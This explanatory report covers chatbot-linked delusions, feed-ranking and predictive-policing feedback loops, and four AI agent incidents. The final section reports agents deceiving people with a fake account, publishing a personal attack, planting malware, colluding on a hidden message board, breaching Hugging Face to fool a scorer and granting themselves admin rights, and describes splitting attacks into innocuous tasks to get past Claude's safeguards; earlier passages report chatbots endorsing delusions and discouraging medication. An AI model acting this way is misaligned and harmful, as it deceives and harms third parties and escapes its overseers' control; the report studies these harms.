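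In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists about their patients' use of chatbots. Thirty-six per cent reported having patients who had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15 per cent reported having patients who had developed distorted thinking or delusions. Many also described benefits, such as patients using chatbots to practise healthy ways of coping.

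These percentages refer to psychologists, not patients. Suppose 100 psychologists each see 50 patients, and 15 of the psychologists have one patient with chatbot-related delusions. Fifteen per cent of the psychologists would report the problem, but it would affect 15 of 5,000 patients, or 0.3 per cent. The survey also relies on each psychologist's judgement of whether a chatbot played a part in the problem. A review of psychiatric case notes cited by Moore and colleagues has a similar limitation. It identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health.

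### A patient's conversation with ChatGPT

Most published accounts of individual cases come from journalists. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient who gave his doctors a chat transcript. His partner and a friend brought the man, who was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history, to a London emergency department about a week after he had taken psychedelic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He had slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he had been talking at length to GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening.

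The chatbot gave some sensible advice, telling him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it replied that he might be "a prototype for what's next". When he asked what mania was, it pointed out that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the hospital had prescribed. He refused it and told the doctors that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

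The doctors detained him for assessment, and he then agreed to take the drug. His care plan ruled out using ChatGPT for the time being. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded, although he later needed a longer voluntary stay. Looking back, he wrote that he had come to depend on the chatbot's responses and had stopped listening to his family, friends and doctors.

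Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed, because sleep, medication, time away from drugs and the ban on ChatGPT all came at the same time. The transcript is better evidence that the chatbot got in the way of treatment than that it caused the illness. Delaying treatment leaves more time for any loop to continue, whatever caused the illness.

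In another published case, reported by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, the patient relapsed into psychosis after returning to the chatbot. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so the case leaves the same uncertainty.

### Whether the illness comes first

The main rival explanation is that people who are already becoming ill use chatbots more. Mania makes people talkative and sleepless, and chatbots are available all night. People have also built new technology into their delusions for at least a century. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed a machine was controlling them from a distance. On this view, the chatbot supplies the subject of the delusion but has little effect on its course.

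The two explanations can both hold, even for the same person. Stevie Chancellor, who worked on the study by Moore and colleagues, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. Psychiatrists distinguish cases where a chatbot worsens an existing illness from those where symptoms appear in someone who was previously well. The rival explanation fits the first kind more easily. But someone with no diagnosis may have been in the early stages of an illness when the conversations began.

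The statistical test by Mehta and colleagues doesn't exclude it either. They found that the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's next message, even after they controlled for the user's earlier ones. Labeling errors could produce this result even if the chatbot had no influence. Their software missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If it misses a user's delusional message but flags the chatbot's echo of it, the echo will appear to predict the user's next delusional message, even though the user had already expressed the delusion.

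Researchers could not ethically try to make people delusional, but they could test ways to protect them. A company that has developed a less sycophantic model or another safeguard could give it to a random half of consenting users a few months before the rest. Psychiatrists who didn't know which version each person had would assess everyone's beliefs, sleep and need for treatment. If the chatbot contributes to illness, the group with the safeguard should do better, whereas if chatbot use is only a symptom, both groups should become ill equally often. A third group, whose chatbot was as flattering as the original but kept no memory of earlier conversations, would help to show whether the harm depends on what users had told it before.

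Such a trial would have to be large or carefully targeted. If 0.07 per cent of users became ill and the safeguard prevented a fifth of the cases, each group would need about 500,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is too many for psychiatrists to interview. About 3,200 per group would be enough if the trial enrolled patients with a 10 per cent risk of an episode while it ran. Clinics for people in the early stages of psychosis could recruit such patients, and could also test a care plan like the one in the London case.

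### Safeguards for vulnerable users

Developers have mostly tried to change what their chatbots write. Google said in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to distinguish gently between subjective experience and objective fact. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. This figure, like OpenAI's scores for GPT-5, is a company's own measurement of its chatbot's replies and doesn't show that fewer users became delusional. In the chat histories that Moore and colleagues collected, GPT-5 also flattered users and endorsed delusions, though the researchers had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

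Reducing flattery may not be enough if mirroring and personalisation also matter. In the same Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association says that many small design choices, including first-person pronouns and follow-up questions, make chatbots feel human. She doubts that companies will give these up while their business depends on keeping people engaged.

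Moore and colleagues would stop general-purpose chatbots from claiming sentience or expressing romantic or platonic attachment to users. The rule would remove a theme found in all 19 chat histories. It would also restrict harmless fiction, but one participant who began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot fell in love with a character it played. It is unknown whether the rule would prevent delusions, because the link between such messages and long conversations may not be causal.

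Some companies restrict who can use a product. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Such a limit would not have covered the four people in the chat histories who gave their age, all of whom were over 30.

The law treats most of these products as ordinary software. Dohnány and colleagues explain that medical device rules don't cover general-purpose chatbots, even when people use them for therapy, because companies don't market them as medical products. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to know they are talking to an AI system. This rule protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, but the people in the chat histories generally knew they were talking to an AI and believed it was conscious. In the United States, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December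 2025 demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output.

Crisis messages are another common safeguard. Several participants in the study by Moore and colleagues went through repeated crises while chatting, which suggests that a helpline number doesn't help everyone. The researchers propose that trained people review flagged conversations and join the chat themselves. That would bring an outside person into the loop when the user may have stopped listening to anyone else. But strangers would also read private conversations, many of them flagged by mistake.

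Doctors and therapists can act without waiting for developers. Dohnány and colleagues suggest asking patients whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people question, whether they have made important decisions on its advice, and whether they talk to friends and family less because of it. The last question matters because friends and family might correct a mistaken belief.

They also propose a central reporting system modelled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which patients and doctors use to report the side effects of medicines. Users, teachers and therapists could report harm from chatbots through the new system. These reports wouldn't show how common the harm is, since many cases would go unreported. But a sudden rise in reports after a model update could alert a developer within weeks, whereas the histories that Moore and colleagues studied reached researchers only after users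 had been harmed.

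## Social media feeds and predictive policing

Other software was learning from behaviour it had helped to cause long before chatbots became popular. Social media companies rank posts by how people reacted to earlier ones, and some police forces have used software that sends patrols to places where officers have already recorded crime.

### How ranking could reward hostility

A chronological feed shows a user the newest posts from the accounts they follow. Most large platforms now use an algorithm instead, which ranks posts higher if it predicts people will react to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a post, sharing it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

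Suppose a man who usually writes about football posts that the other party's voters are traitors. Some readers share the post, and others reply angrily. The algorithm counts both as engagement and shows the post to more people. He gets far more attention than he got for football, so he writes another attack, and other users notice what worked. The algorithm then learns from the reactions to these new posts.

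Researchers have studied the links in this loop separately. On how attention affects what authors write, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a 2021 study by William Brady and colleagues. The study found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later, and that they adapted to what was normal in their network. The study measured what people wrote, which may differ from how angry they felt.

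It is less certain that hostility increases engagement. In an exploratory analysis in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, ranking by engagement would promote political posts without favouring the most hostile ones.

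### What Twitter's algorithm selected

Milli and colleagues tested what the algorithm promoted by comparing two lists of posts for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One list contained the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for that user, and the other contained the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated the posts from both lists in random order.

The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings of the chronological posts varied). Among political posts, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's posts were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Each person rated both lists, so differences between users can't explain these results.

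For each post, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People may react to things they would not choose on reflection, which is also a problem with the ratings that chatbot developers collect.

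Ranking posts by what users say they want would not remove all the hostility, however. When Milli and colleagues did this, the selected posts were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the new ranking dropped posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common, so some of the hostility in feeds reflects what readers want and not just how the algorithm works.

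The study captured only one moment, and the algorithm also influenced the chronological list used for comparison. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and they may write posts in the style it promotes. The comparison could therefore miss part of the algorithm's long-term effect.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) to measure how hostile political posts affected the people who saw them. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension for the study. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

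After three days without changes, the extension reordered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants. In the other, it showed half of the 529 participants additional hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a study published in *Science* in November 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts in their feeds felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in Americans' affective polarization (hostility between supporters of opposing parties).

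The two effects were similar in size, although one experiment cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91 per cent and the other raised it by only 23 per cent. Adding a few hostile posts may therefore do as much harm as removing most of them does good. But both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals running from about 0.2 to more than 4 degrees, so the true effects could differ greatly.

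These results show that hostile posts affect people, at least for a short time. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the change in feelings lasted. Participants reported more anger and sadness while reading feeds with extra hostile posts, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions.

The experiment found no evidence of a return effect, since the changed feeds did not significantly affect how much people posted, replied or shared, which is the behaviour the algorithm learns from. However, it could have missed a fairly large effect. People whose feeds had extra hostile posts shared 1.07 per cent of what they saw, about twice the 0.52 per cent in the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

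The browser extension also let the researchers work without the company's cooperation. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, explain that experiments on a platform's features generally require such cooperation, which companies rarely give. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the extension had removed no posts, because doing so could raise concerns about censorship. A platform could likewise reduce people's exposure to hostile posts without deleting them.

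### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the platform's whole algorithm, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of post. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

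| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

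The effects are percentage-point differences from people who kept their original feed. All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. The shift in opinion seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The content of the feeds helps explain the direction of the shift. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common, and posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

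Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off had little effect because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm followed more conservative activists than those who kept the chronological feed. If they had switched back, their feeds would have contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

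This is part of a closed loop, because the algorithm influenced whom people followed, and those choices changed what X would show them next, even in an unranked feed. But Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether the changed feed led people to follow additional conservative accounts. The effect could last without growing, since someone who follows a new activist and never unfollows them will see that activist's posts for years, even if the posts don't lead to more follows.

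The conclusion that turning the algorithm off doesn't reverse its effect comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, not from turning it on and then off for the same people. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that are harder to measure, such as how much they want to control what they see.

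### Why other experiments found little change

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Other studies found little evidence that Google's search engine or YouTube's recommendations trap people in a narrow range of opinions. Milli and colleagues point out that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests they were looking for such material.

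The Meta result shows that switching to a chronological feed is a weak remedy. It doesn't rule out that the algorithm influenced people earlier, because the accounts they already follow may preserve that influence. Quitting the platform may do more than switching feeds, since deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. But deactivation also removes friends, advertisements and news, so this reduction can't be attributed to the ranking algorithm.

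Experiments on individuals also miss any effect that ranking has on what users post. Suppose 8 in every 100 posts would be hostile on a platform without ranking, but users have learned to write 10 because ranking rewards hostile posts. Ranking then raises the number that readers see to 12. Researchers who give a few thousand people a chronological feed will compare 12 with 10 and find an effect of 2. The full effect is 4, which they miss because those people still see posts written for everyone else's ranked feeds. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another.

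The effect may also be small or differ between outcomes. X's algorithm changed opinions about current events, but turning it on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization. This seems to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that hostile posts increase polarization. The results may differ because the algorithm changed many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, and some of those changes offset the effect of the hostile posts. The immediate reactions that Milli and colleagues measured may also fade before they accumulate.

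The evidence therefore indicates that X's algorithm modestly shifted some political opinions in 2023. This doesn't show that feed algorithms are responsible for political hostility in general, because people also choose whom to follow, and many want to read attacks on their opponents.

### Patrols that find crime where they go

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Some records come from residents' reports, and others from crimes officers discover on patrol. Because officers can discover crime only where they go, the software influences its own future data. This resembles performative prediction, except that the prediction can change the records without changing the amount of crime.

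*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crimes in district A, and black balls those in district B. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

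Suppose the districts have equal crime, the urn starts with one ball of each colour and, for simplicity, the officer discovers one crime on every patrol. If the officer happens to go to A three times in a row, the records change as follows.

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | Red and black balls after the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 red, 1 black |
| 2 | 67% | 3 red, 1 black |
| 3 | 75% | 4 red, 1 black |

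The chance of this sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the chance of three patrols in B is the same. So half of the time, one of two identical districts will have four fifths of the recorded crime after three days.

More patrols don't correct the mistake. With four red balls and one black, the officer has an 80 per cent chance of going to A, so on average 80 per cent of new discoveries will come from A. The loop gain is 1, because the imbalance in the records produces an equal imbalance in the new data. As balls accumulate, each new one changes the proportions less, and the share of patrols settles near the level that chance produced in the early draws.

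Ensign and colleagues use a beta distribution to describe how likely each long-run share is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With ten of each, A's share will end up between about 39 and 61 per cent roughly two times in three.

An old imbalance can last for the same reason. In the researchers' data, the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If the model started with these numbers of balls and the two districts actually had equal crime, the first would keep getting about 62 per cent of the patrols.

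### When one district has more crime

Ensign and colleagues proved that if the districts have different crime rates, all patrols will eventually go to the one with more crime. This happens even if officers discover crime on 11 per cent of visits to that district and 10 per cent of visits to the other, because each discovery attracts more visits, which lead to more discoveries.

This process can take a very long time, however. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, the model's rules imply that police would have to record about 300,000 more before one district received twice as many patrols as the other. It is faster if crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records, which gives each new discovery more weight.

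Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two Oakland districts, using estimates of drug crime and deleting 1 per cent of the crime records each day. The researchers' goal was for patrols to be in proportion to crime, which would have sent officers to the district with more crime 57 per cent of the time. When the records contained only crimes discovered by officers, the simulation ended up sending officers to that district almost all the time.

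Reports from residents dampen the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. Suppose the districts have equal crime and a report counts as much as a discovery. If A gets 80 per cent of the patrols, it will produce only 60 per cent of the new records. A's share of patrols is 30 points above an even split, but its share of records is only 10 points above, so the gain is one third and the imbalance fades. With the unequal Oakland rates, the model would settle at about 60 per cent instead of the correct 57. This improvement depends on residents of both districts reporting crime equally reliably, but Ensign and colleagues note that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

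### Correcting the records

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. In the urn model, the officer who discovers a crime draws a second ball and records the crime only if this ball has the other colour. The larger a district's share of the patrols, the more of its discoveries the software ignores.

Suppose that over 1,000 days, officers patrol A 800 times and B 200 times, and discover a crime on one patrol in ten. They find 80 crimes in A and 20 in B. The software keeps 20 per cent of the discoveries from A and 80 per cent of those from B, which leaves 16 from each. The new records reflect the equal crime rates, and patrols gradually become more equal too.

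Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on a version of PredPol, a commercial program, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. With the correction, the program's division of patrols fluctuated around the correct share, whereas without it the division varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at that share. A police force could apply the correction without access to the program's internal workings, because it only filters the data that goes in.

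The correction removes the effect of sending more patrols, but it can't remove other biases. If officers in A recorded minor offences that officers in B ignored, and so made twice as many records per patrol, the corrected urn would send two thirds of patrols to A even if the districts had equal crime. The filter also throws away genuine discoveries, which slows learning.

This research demonstrates a closed loop in a model, but not in a police force. Ensign and colleagues write that researchers have "empirically shown" such loops, but the work they cite, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, was also a simulation, which combined real crime records from Oakland with an artificial population of drug users. Neither team followed a police force to see whether the software's advice changed its patrols, the patrols changed its records, and the new records changed the advice.

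A case from Chicago supports the first link by showing that a different kind of software can redirect officers on a large scale. The city's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire from sound, in 2016. According to CSET, a 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest. The case does not show that officers' discoveries led to more alerts. It also suggests that police software could weaken the damping that residents' crime reports provide, because residents who wait longer for help may report fewer crimes.

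### From feeds to chatbots

Li and colleagues argue that the history of social media should change how developers assess chatbots. Checking posts one at a time for threats or misinformation can miss the harm from a feed that shows someone the same narrow view every day. Similarly, a user might repeatedly ask a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply could be sympathetic and reasonable, but together the replies could make other explanations for the quarrel harder to consider.

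They call the danger accumulative AI risk, which develops through the repetition, order or persistence of interactions. Their paper builds on the work of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose account of accumulating harms Jedlička criticised. They use "trajectory neglect" to mean the tendency to underestimate such harms because safety assessments concentrate on dramatic events and individual answers. A gradual loss of independent judgement may have other causes, and it leaves no evidence comparable to a dangerous answer, which can be copied and inspected.

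Li and colleagues suggest four reasons why the loop may be tighter in a chatbot than in a feed:

- A chatbot can write a new reply for the user, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts.
- It can learn from what people say about their fears and relationships, as well as from what they click on.
- Where it has a memory, it can carry this information into later conversations.
- People use the same chatbot for work, shopping and personal problems, so something it learns in one area can affect its advice in another.

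A chatbot also doesn't depend on human authors learning what gets attention. But other authors don't imitate a successful reply in a private chat, so hostility can't spread from writer to writer as it might on social media.

The X experiment raises the question of whether a chatbot's memory could preserve earlier influence in the same way as a list of followed accounts. Researchers could test this by letting people use a chatbot with memory for several weeks and then erasing the memory for a random half. If people's opinions then stayed the same in both groups, the influence would no longer depend on the chatbot's memory.

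Li and colleagues present the tighter loop as a hypothesis about design, not as a measured difference between chatbots and feeds. They also don't assume that repeated use is harmful, and they cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

Li and colleagues describe a four-week experiment by Cathy Fang and colleagues in which neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on the outcomes measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but as in the cases of delusion, their problems may have led them to use it heavily.

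## Incidents in which people and AI agents caused harm together

A feed or a chatbot usually does harm through a person who reads it and then acts. An AI agent can also do harm directly, because it can send emails, run code and log in to other people's computers. Since late 2025, two AI companies, a British government institute and a programmer have published accounts of agents doing some of these things.

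Five questions help separate what people contributed to each incident from what the AI did: who supplied the goal, the means (skills and tools), the persistence to continue after a setback, the access to accounts and networks, and the correction that stopped the harm. In a burglary, the burglar usually supplies the first four, and a neighbour or the police supply the correction. An owner who leaves a window open also supplies some of the access.

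### A spying campaign with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

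The human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude needed a person's approval to move from exploring a network to attacking it, to use stolen passwords to get further in, and to decide which data to take. So if this was what Ngo calls a misaligned coalition, people were in charge of it.

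The estimate is hard to check. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and speed of requests, and could see only what the group did with Claude. If its records showed 90 hours of work by Claude and 10 by people, but the operators had spent another 30 hours checking results with other tools, Claude's share would be 69 per cent instead of 90. The operators had plenty to check, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Some security researchers doubted the account for this reason when it came out.

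Claude's errors weakened the feedback loop by slowing the group down. Anthropic spent ten days banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations. This may have come too late for some of them, since there were signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams.

### An agent with loose instructions

Matplotlib is a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. A post on the agent's blog then accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

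The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. He gave the agent its own accounts and had it set up a schedule for finding projects, submitting code and checking for replies. He then mostly left it alone, apart from short messages such as "Respond how you want." He said he neither asked for the blog post nor read it before it appeared, and that when the agent told him about the criticism, he told it to act more professionally.

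The agent got its personality from a file of plain-English instructions, which described it as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and not stand down when it was right. Nothing in the file was designed to get around a model's safeguards. As with the profit setting in the die-roll experiments, asking for stubbornness may have been enough to produce behaviour that nobody described, in this case a personal attack.

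It is unclear how much of that stubbornness came from the operator. The file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so the agent may have written some of the lines in the published version.

Most of the story depends on the operator's word. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server the agent used, which might have held a record of what he told it. He had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company has the whole record. Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post on its own, but a person could have written it or asked for it. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a lot of activity by people pretending to be AI. Ars Technica withdrew an article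 about the case because it included quotations that AI had made up.

Shambaugh could refuse the code but couldn't stop the agent. The operator, who could have stopped it, let it run for six days after the post appeared. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side.

### The student who spotted the malware

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether new models could help with cyberattacks. In late July 2026, it set agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. Staff had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 runs. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

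In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 mistook a real programmer for part of the exercise. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the programmer's email address used a domain the agent had seen in the test environment. The agent submitted malicious code to the programmer's open-source project, a network scanner called myNetwork.

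Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, was looking for projects that would improve his chances of an internship. He noticed the code and posted a warning that it contained malware. The agent denied this, altered the code and created a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer, to support its denial. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary mentions delaying the second account's comment to make it look independent.

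Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer then rejected the code. The isolation mattered because the agent briefly gained access to the environment where a suspicious user, apparently Demir, tested the code.

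Demir and the agent briefly influenced each other. His warning changed what the agent wrote, and the agent's replies made him less confident. A less careful person might have withdrawn the warning, which would have made it easier for the agent to win over the maintainer. Demir prevented this by finding evidence that the agent didn't control.

He and the maintainer protected the project, but they didn't know they were dealing with an AI system and had no way to switch it off. AISI's staff separately shut down every run within an hour of an alert from their security software, which had detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

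The staff had also made the harm more likely. They mistakenly gave some agents the instructions for an easier version of the challenge, and those agents concluded that no permitted solution existed. This may have led them to try forbidden ones, but agents also broke the limits in some runs with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online. Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing filters. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, and it still can't say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

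### The breach at Hugging Face

Earlier in July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers had given the agents hacking tasks to measure how well their models could exploit software weaknesses, and had removed safeguards that OpenAI's products have. Unlike AISI, they had tried to keep the agents off the internet. No malicious user was involved.

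The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another notes in an internal service that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board in about five days. Two of the three investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk. Some agents also got onto the internet, where they came across passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

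The accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the right answers by a shortcut, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. On this account, the agents broke in mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

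OpenAI's choices help to explain why the agents didn't give up. The company had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products allow. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

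Training had also rewarded the model for breaking limits. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no permitted way to set it. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run. This is a feedback loop between a model and an automatic reward. People designed the reward, but this loop could run without changing what they wanted.

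A second loop ran among the agents. When one of them found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and posted it on the board, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and began using the weakness, and some posted further discoveries of their own. No person was reading the board, so nobody could object. Participation fell after a day or so, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

People had several chances to intervene earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same set of tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, they took the compromised software service offline but resumed testing two days later with new restrictions. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, a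 week after the main attack ended.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall by more than 99% when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. These are the company's own figures, from the same kind of test rather than from ordinary use.

### Shared causes without a loop

| | Spying campaign | Matplotlib post | AISI's test | Hugging Face breach |
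|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Operators | Operator wanted code contributions; the attack apparently came from the agent | Staff set a challenge; the agent chose a real target | Researchers set tasks; the agents tried to fool the scorer |
| Means | Claude's labour and the operators' software | Models from several companies | Mythos 5 without its filters | Two OpenAI models with fewer safeguards |
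| Persistence | Operators and their software | Personality file | The agent, perhaps partly because of wrong instructions | Training, very hard tasks and long runs |
| Access | Claude stole passwords; operators approved their use | Operator supplied accounts | Staff supplied the internet; the agent made fake identities | Agents broke out and used exposed passwords and keys |
| Correction | Anthropic | Maintainer refused the code; operator acted late | Student, maintainer and AISI's staff | Hugging Face detected the breach; OpenAI acted late |

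People and AI both contributed to all four incidents, but the incidents mostly show one-way amplification rather than feedback loops between them. In the first, AI amplified the aims of spies who already wanted secrets before they used Claude. In the others, people's settings amplified the AI's behaviour. The staff at AISI and OpenAI wanted to measure what their models could do, and there is no sign that the agents gave them a more harmful aim.

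This is partly because of how people investigate incidents. They start from the harm and work back to its causes, and their records often end when someone stops the agent. Records seldom include what the people in charge would have attempted after a second or third success.

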